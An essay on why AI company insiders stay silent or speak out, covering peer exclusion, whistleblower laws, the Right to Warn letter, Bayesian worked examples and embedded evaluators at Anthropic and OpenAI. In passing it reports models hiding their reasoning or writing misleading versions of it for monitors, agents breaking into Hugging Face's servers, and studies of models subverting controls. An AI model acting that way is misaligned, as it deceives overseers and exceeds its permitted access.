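In AIWI's cases, Google employees took collective action to support Jack Poulson, who objected in 2018 to AI tools for authoritarian surveillance, and Timnit Gebru, who was in dispute with the company in 2020 over research on the risks of large language models. When many people protest together, it is also hard to shun any one of them. At OpenAI, for example, 394 employees signed a petition on the pace of AI development, according to Korbak and colleagues.

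Some dissenters have also found good jobs. Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI with Sutskever, left in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2024). The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made Kim its president about nine months after xAI dismissed him. AIWI concludes from its named cases that outcomes "are not universally negative", and that many of the whistleblowers founded nonprofits or kept working in the field.

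News of a dispute spreads quickly among six AI companies, but they also compete hard for the same researchers, so someone who criticises one may still find work at another. Leike's criticism of OpenAI, for example, was unlikely to offend Anthropic. Coxon may find it harder to get similar work, because he criticised the whole race to build advanced AI.

The safety community can also give dissenters a salary, a professional reputation and new colleagues, which the distant public can't. That gives them an advantage over the accountant who reports her employer in a small town. But this support probably depends on what they say. Leike and Kim said what many people in that community already believed, and a nonprofit that campaigns about AI risk has good reason to hire someone who can say it from experience. A researcher who reported financial misconduct at a safety nonprofit, or who thought colleagues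 were exaggerating a danger to win funding, would be criticising the people who might otherwise have helped. None of the cases described here shows how the community would treat such a researcher.

The successful careers are also an unrepresentative sample. Well-known researchers can find work because employers already want them, and journalists follow what they do next. A data-centre technician who loses a job after reporting a security lapse may never appear in any list of cases.

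### What company policies and laws can reach

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first major AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy. Transformer criticised the policy for being general and offering few specific guarantees, and noted that reports went through OpenAI's legal team, which would have to defend the company if the complaint became a lawsuit. Anthropic followed with its own policy, and The Information reports that OpenAI has since updated its policy, which may push other companies to do the same.

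A published policy lets staff see where they can take a concern, but it doesn't prove that anyone will handle it well. AIWI rates companies on how open they are about their policies and stresses that the ratings do not measure whether the policies work. It has also asked companies to publish figures on how often staff use the channels and what happens afterwards. These would be more useful if they included how people who raised concerns said their colleagues had treated them.

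The law in this area is a patchwork:

- California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, protects staff who report breaches of the act or specific and substantial dangers to public health or safety. It covers a narrower group of workers than SB 1047, the earlier bill that Newsom vetoed, and sets a higher bar for what counts as a protected disclosure.

- New York's RAISE Act takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main duties are to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. These concern what a company tells the state and the public, and only indirectly help an employee who has fallen out with a manager.

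- In the European Union, the AI Act has its own provisions for whistleblowers at AI companies, in addition to the whistleblower directive. The EU has also launched a tool through which they can report securely.

- The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill in the June 2026 poll, would add federal protection if Congress passed it.

Whistleblowers can also sue under older laws. Kim is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under California law over a dismissal that happened before SB 53 took effect. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm Debevoise, lists retaliation claims under state law among the risks to companies.

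These laws work best against decisions that an employer makes and can reverse. A court can examine why xAI dismissed Kim and award him money if the reason was unlawful. But the company may argue that it acted for another reason, as OpenAI has about Korbak, Wang and Balesni, and the employee then has to answer that argument.

Avoidance by peers is much harder to address through law. Suppose an engineer reports a safety breach and keeps her job, but two teammates stop asking her to review their code and a friend at another company stops answering her questions about job openings. SB 53 gives her no way to make the friend reply. The EU directive does cover ostracism, but she would struggle to prove that her report caused it.

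The law might still help her indirectly. In the Australian surveys, colleagues seldom retaliated unless managers did too. If a law makes managers more careful, colleagues may have less reason to think they can safely join in. Confidential reporting could also help, but on a team of five where only two people had seen the test results, her teammates could probably guess who made the report.

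## How fear of exclusion shapes what AI insiders tell the public

Most of what the public hears from inside AI companies comes from people who have left or who stay anonymous. This is roughly what we would expect if insiders feared losing their colleagues and friends. But confidentiality agreements, unsold shares and honest doubt would have much the same effect, and insiders who explain why they hold back mostly mention contracts and retaliation by their employer. Whatever the cause, a lack of warnings from these companies is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. How much to trust the warnings that do come out depends on which insiders are too afraid to speak.

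### Who speaks, and when

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They asked companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel for raising concerns about risks with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to let staff raise these concerns in public. They also wanted protection for people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former OpenAI employees, according to Time, and the other two were from Google DeepMind.

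| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
|---|---|---|
| Current staff | 1 | 4 |
| Former staff | 6 | 2 |

All four current OpenAI employees who signed withheld their names. This fits the idea that people speak openly once they no longer have to face their colleagues, but thirteen signatures are a small sample. If anonymity were unrelated to current employment, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

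In the resignation statements too, people left first and criticised afterwards. Kokotajlo left OpenAI "due to losing confidence that it would behave responsibly" around the arrival of human-level AI, Quartz reported. Jan Leike criticised OpenAI's priorities as he left in 2024, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on the day he spoke in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had earlier left Google so that he could discuss the risks of AI more openly, according to Fortune (2023).

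Resigning protects an AI insider from only some kinds of exclusion. Her former teammates can no longer leave her out of meetings, but friends and housemates in the industry can still cut her off. If she mainly feared losing them, resigning would not free her to talk. It does remove the fear of dismissal, so the habit of resigning before speaking out suggests that insiders fear their managers more than the wider AI community.

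The date of the letter points the same way. It appeared within weeks of the news about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. Nobody's friendships had changed that spring, whereas the contracts had just become an embarrassment to OpenAI. (The publicity may also simply have made it a good moment for a letter.)

Some current staff speak under their own names, and they tend to be in secure positions. Neel Nanda, the one current employee who signed the letter by name, worked at Google DeepMind, while the argument that spring was mostly about OpenAI. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X in September 2026 that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). He was quoting an essay by his chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hubinger might well have said the same if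 Amodei had disagreed, but outsiders can't tell, because agreeing with the boss in public carries little risk.

It is harder to find out whether the people who speak were already estranged from their teams, as Spoelma and colleagues' work on ostracised employees would suggest. Kokotajlo had lost faith in OpenAI's leaders, but that does not mean he was estranged from his colleagues. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 wrote warmly of their former colleagues. None of the resignation statements described here reveals much about how the writer got on with colleagues.

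Sorting may matter too, as it did in Reuben and Stephenson's game. If worried researchers move from one company to another, fewer people at the first company voice concerns, even if no one there has become more afraid.

### Anonymous and joint statements

The largest recent body of insider testimony is almost entirely anonymous. For her report of 24 November 2026, Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They told her that many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

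Anonymity on this scale shows that people at both companies expect consequences for speaking openly, but it doesn't show who would impose them. An engineer will ask a reporter to leave out her name whether she fears losing her job or her friends.

It also makes the testimony harder to weigh. The "more than two dozen" people are sources, some of whom work outside the two companies. The claim about "many employees" is the sources' impression of what their colleagues think, and people who are alarmed may talk mostly to others who are alarmed. Thousands of people work at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the sources could be a small fraction of those who have these fears or most of them. But in the statements Mills quotes, company spokespeople do not dispute that staff have these fears. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic's said that the hardest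 safety work was still ahead. If either company thought its staff were broadly content, it could easily have said so.

Signing jointly offers another kind of protection, because a team can hardly shun everyone on a list. But every signatory has to accept the text, which probably favours general wording. A former employee with a strong opinion about one launch may have to settle for a sentence about "financial incentives" to get the other twelve to sign.

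### What insiders leave out

The Right to Warn letter accused no colleague and described no incident. It criticized AI companies as a class, saying they have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Coxon similarly attacked the race between companies. Some sources in Mills's report were more pointed and called executives out of touch with the danger, but they were criticizing superiors they probably don't spend time with.

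The more technical claims are also vague. According to Mills, her sources said the newest models are difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. The published article does not identify the tests or the teams that ran them. One researcher predicted that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully". The warning is serious, but it contains no accusation, and someone with no inside knowledge could have made it.

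If fear of exclusion shapes what AI insiders tell the public, it probably does so by discouraging them from naming colleagues. Saying that a named teammate skipped a test may end a friendship, while saying that the industry is moving too fast will not. But insiders may also have good reasons, unrelated to fear, for leaving out names. They may think it unfair to blame one engineer for a decision the whole company made, or there may be no guilty colleague to name. If the danger comes from competition between companies, a general complaint is also the accurate one.

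The open letter from the three fired researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, is more detailed about particular messages, meetings and accusations, presumably because they were answering charges against themselves. They still directed their criticism at the company. They wrote that OpenAI's statements had left former colleagues afraid to work in ways that were "until last week" an integral part of the job (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust".

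### Other reasons to keep quiet

At least four other causes could produce the same gaps as fear of exclusion, and each should affect somewhat different people.

| Reason for silence | Whom it should silence most | What should loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of exclusion | People whose friends mostly work in AI | Support from colleagues, or friends elsewhere |
| Confidentiality duties | Current and former staff alike, mainly on details | Release from the agreement |
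| Money | People with shares they can't yet sell | A chance to sell |
| Real uncertainty | Anyone whose evidence is ambiguous | Clearer evidence |
| Respect for colleagues | People who would have to name someone | A private channel |

Confidentiality has the most direct support as a reason insiders publish few specifics. Hilton and colleagues wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns" to anyone except the companies. They also accepted that companies may protect trade secrets, and that once an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff should try it first. Even brave people will publish few specifics if they accept those limits.

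Some of the signatories also said that they feared "various forms of retaliation", but they didn't list coldness from colleagues among them. The omission is only weak evidence that they didn't fear it, because the letter made demands of companies, which can rewrite a contract but can't order anyone to stay friends. People may also find it easier to say that a contract prevents them from speaking than to admit they fear losing friends.

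Money would be the easiest cause of silence to test. Anthropic has now sold shares to the public. If staff there have kept quiet to protect the value of shares they couldn't sell, some should speak more openly once they can sell. If they mainly fear their friends' reaction, being able to sell should make no difference.

Outsiders can easily underestimate how uncertain insiders are. METR, the nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw a great deal of private evidence about how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite unsure what to make of it. An employee who saw the same data may have said nothing in public because they were unsure what it meant.

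Contracts and the fear of dismissal probably explain most of the detail missing from what AI insiders tell the public. Fear of exclusion may matter more to whether they name colleagues. The obvious way to find out would be to compare what the same people say in public and in private, but nobody has done this.

### What a warning is worth, and what silence is worth

Readers outside the companies can't observe fear, but they can work out how much difference it would make. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI company has a serious safety problem, and that fifty insiders are in a position to know. Each decides independently whether to speak. An insider speaks with probability 2% if the problem is serious and 0.2% if it isn't, perhaps because they have misread something. All these numbers are invented. The calculation then goes as follows:

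1. If the problem is serious, all fifty stay silent with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.364. At least one speaks with probability 0.636.

2. If it isn't serious, all fifty stay silent with probability 0.998⁵⁰, or about 0.905. At least one speaks with probability 0.095.

3. Hearing a warning is therefore 0.636 / 0.095 ≈ 6.7 times as probable if the problem is serious. This number is the likelihood ratio.

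4. The odds of a serious problem were 20 to 80, or 0.25, before anyone spoke. Multiplying by 6.7 gives about 1.67, which is a chance of 1.67 / 2.67, or 63%.

5. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.364 / 0.905 ≈ 0.40. The odds fall to about 0.10 and the chance to 9%.

Fear changes these results in different ways depending on whom it silences:

| | Each speaks if serious | Each speaks if not | Chance after a warning | Chance after silence |
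|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little fear | 2% | 0.2% | 63% | 9% |
| Fear silences everyone equally | 0.5% | 0.05% | 69% | 17% |
| Fear silences only accurate warnings | 0.5% | 0.2% | 37% | 18% |
| Fear mostly stops false alarms | 1% | 0.05% | 80% | 13% |

In the second row, fear has cut both rates to a quarter, and a warning is slightly stronger evidence than before because the silence of the other insiders means less. Where insiders talk freely, the silence of the other 49 counts against a lone speaker, and exactly one warning raises the chance only to 51%. Where fear keeps nearly everybody quiet, one warning raises it to 67%.

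When insiders fear exclusion, the public usually hears nothing about a serious problem. A serious problem produces at least one warning 64% of the time when insiders have little fear, but 22% of the time when fear makes them less likely to speak up.

The third row assumes that people who would warn whether or not there was a real problem still speak because they have nothing to lose, as when someone is already estranged from the team. People who would have warned only of a real problem keep quiet to stay on good terms with their colleagues. False alarms then continue at the old rate, while accurate warnings become rarer. A warning is still evidence of a serious problem, but it raises the probability only to 37%.

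Silence becomes less reassuring in every row below the first. This happens whenever fear lowers the rate of accurate warnings by at least as many percentage points as the rate of false alarms. If fear stopped mainly false alarms and hardly any accurate warnings, silence could become more reassuring.

### When insiders influence one another

The fifty insiders in the example never talk to one another, unlike people at an AI company. If insiders did decide independently and had little fear of exclusion, a second speaker would add a lot of evidence. The chance of a serious problem would be 91% if exactly two spoke, compared with 51% if only one did.

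Suppose instead that the fifty form five groups of ten friends, and each group decides as one, with the same probabilities of 2% and 0.2%. Hearing from at least one group raises the chance to 71%, while silence lowers it only to 19%, because silence now reflects five decisions rather than fifty. A letter signed by all ten members of a single group would raise the chance to 70%, but a reader who mistook the signatures for ten separate decisions would put it at nearly 100%.

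The thirteen signatories of the Right to Warn letter agreed on a text, so their decisions to sign weren't independent. The events of that spring were also connected. Kokotajlo resigned before he signed, and VentureBeat noted that the departures of Leike and Ilya Sutskever had already added to concern about OpenAI's safety practices. Anyone adding up resignations and signatures would count some people twice and miss how much the others had influenced one another.

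One person's example can also make it easier for others to speak. After Coxon resigned, two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Their replies are some evidence that he was right, but weaker evidence than if they had spoken first, because his resignation had made agreement safer whether or not he was right. A dismissal can discourage people across a whole company from speaking. If forty people go quiet in the week after a colleague loses her job, their silence is a response to that one event and is little evidence of what each of them thinks of the risk.

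### Costly warnings and unrepresentative witnesses

Giving up shares, a job and perhaps friends to issue a warning is good evidence of sincerity but much weaker evidence of accuracy, because a sincere person who has misread the data will make the same sacrifice. A common argument is that someone who makes this sacrifice deserves more belief than someone who risks nothing. The last row of the table shows the argument at its best, with a warning raising the chance to 80%, but that requires the expected losses to deter false alarms more than accurate ones. This is likely if most false alarms come from people who want attention or revenge, and unlikely if most come from honest mistakes.

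Those who speak are few, as sceptics point out, but that alone is no reason to disbelieve them. In the second row of the table, speakers are a quarter as common as in the first, yet a warning is stronger evidence of a serious problem. Sceptics also call them unrepresentative, and they may indeed be more anxious or less attached to their teams than the colleagues who stay silent. Even so, in the third row, where such people are responsible for many of the warnings, hearing from one nearly doubles the chance of a serious problem. Their testimony would be worthless as evidence only if they were just as likely to speak when nothing was wrong.

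It is useful to ask whether that particular person would have said the same thing if the company had been safe. Coxon had worked at both companies he criticised and gave up his equity to leave, which makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who had always been hostile. Leike also gave up a senior post, but he soon had a job at a rival that had reason to welcome his criticism, so he probably lost less by speaking out. The public would learn less from a former employee who had opposed the company's plans from the start and did so again, even at great personal sacrifice.

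Details that outsiders can check matter more than an insider's character. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, people could tell that something had gone wrong without having to judge any insider.

### Reports under intimidation

The example doesn't explain where the fear comes from. In practice, an employer may create it, and may adjust its threats to how outsiders respond to reports. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) models this as a three-player game. A principal, such as a regulator, wants to act against an agent who misbehaves, but relies on reports it can't verify from a monitor, the potential whistleblower. The agent can threaten to punish the monitor if the principal intervenes.

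Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that a regulator that responds too readily to reports stops receiving them. If it inspects a company whenever it receives a report, and never otherwise, each inspection reveals that an employee has talked. This makes the company's threat of retaliation more effective. If the company punishes her after every inspection, she is certain to be punished if she reports and never punished if she stays silent, so she will probably stay silent.

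Their remedy is for the principal, here a regulator, to make its response depend less on whether the insider reports. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the regulator inspects after 60% of reports and in 20% of cases without one. If the company still punishes the insider after every inspection, she faces a 60% risk of punishment if she reports and a 20% risk if she doesn't. Reporting now adds 40 percentage points to her risk, compared with 100 when the regulator inspected after every report and never without one. The drawback is that the regulator ignores some true reports and inspects some innocent companies.

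The theory also implies that a company shouldn't be judged by its number of complaints, because few reports may mean either good conduct or effective threats. Chassang and Padró i Miquel find that a regulator can still learn from reports it can't verify, if it accounts for how its own policy changes what people are willing to tell it.

Newspaper readers can't carry out random inspections, but insiders and reporters can help hide a source by leaving out details. If an article doesn't say which test a model failed, many people could have been the source. This vagueness makes public warnings about AI hard to evaluate, but it may be part of the reason anyone gives them.

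The model fits managers much better than colleagues. The agent in the model makes a deliberate threat and needs to know when to carry it out, but colleagues who drift away from a whistleblower have made no threat and can act on a hunch. In Sommerfeldt's follow-up experiment, students who didn't know which teammate had reported the misconduct avoided more of their teammates. Blurring may protect the whistleblower from her boss but make everyone on her team a little more suspicious of one another.

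Another theoretical paper, *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019), explains why several witnesses may be no better than one. In its model, a powerful person may abuse several people, and each victim is more willing to report if others will too. If conviction would bring severe punishment, the abuser has reason to limit the number of victims. Someone who has been abused should then expect the others to have less to report, and may stay silent for fear of being the only accuser. Reports can then contain almost no information, and abuse can be common. Pei and Strulovici suggest lighter punishment as one remedy, which is counterintuitive but would give the abuser less reason to limit the number of victims.

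*Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2020) reaches a similar result when witnesses risk retaliation and a court adds up accusations to decide whether the defendant committed at least one offence. Neither model closely matches AI companies. But a company that lets only two or three people see each worrying test result, even purely for security, would create a similar problem, because each of those people would know that hardly anyone else could back them up.

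### Evaluators inside the companies

In the second half of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the companies. The evaluators can ask staff directly, and silence in answer to a question is far more informative than silence in general. Suppose an evaluator picks five of the fifty insiders at random and asks each in confidence whether there is a serious problem. Each has a 50% chance of saying yes if there is one and a 10% chance if there isn't. If all five say no, the chance of a serious problem falls from 20% to about 1%. In the earlier example, public silence from all fifty never lowered that chance below 9%.

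The gain depends on the evaluator choosing whom to ask and on the insiders trusting the promise of confidentiality. If the company picked five contented people who would say no whether or not their answers were confidential, the evaluator would learn nothing from them.

Anthropic has gone further towards meeting them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that it had started giving a team from METR "employee-like access". The team, equal to about two and a half full-time staff, worked there for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews with employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before.

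Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it did so to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on what was removed. Readers still have to trust someone, but that can be an outsider who has seen the evidence instead of an employee who may not be allowed to discuss it.

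METR has also disagreed publicly with its host. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An employee who wrote the same thing would have put her standing at some risk.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four assessors. Each has a defined technical task. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, for instance, describes six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether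 models try to subvert the controls on them.

The rules on talking to staff are the weak point. If an employee whom OpenAI has not already approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's terms, the agent (OpenAI) then learns who the monitor (the employee) is. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

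Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and welcomes the programme, but considers it well short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI may not demand cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. But someone at OpenAI has to read each request for confirmation, and may guess who prompted it. An employee who believes Korbak's disputed claim that OpenAI fired him over his contact with METR will also hesitate to talk to an assessor.

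Evaluators may feel some of the same social pressure as the staff they interview. In September, Gyges (2026) quoted METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Anthropic asks its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to rule out in a field this small. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic two months later is some evidence that these ties don't prevent criticism, though it doesn't address another of Gyges's objections, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

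Evaluators could also collect the evidence that is most lacking by asking people who have raised a concern how their teammates treated them afterwards. OpenAI's four assessors are there to study the models, and a training run will not show whether an engineer's friends have stopped talking to her.
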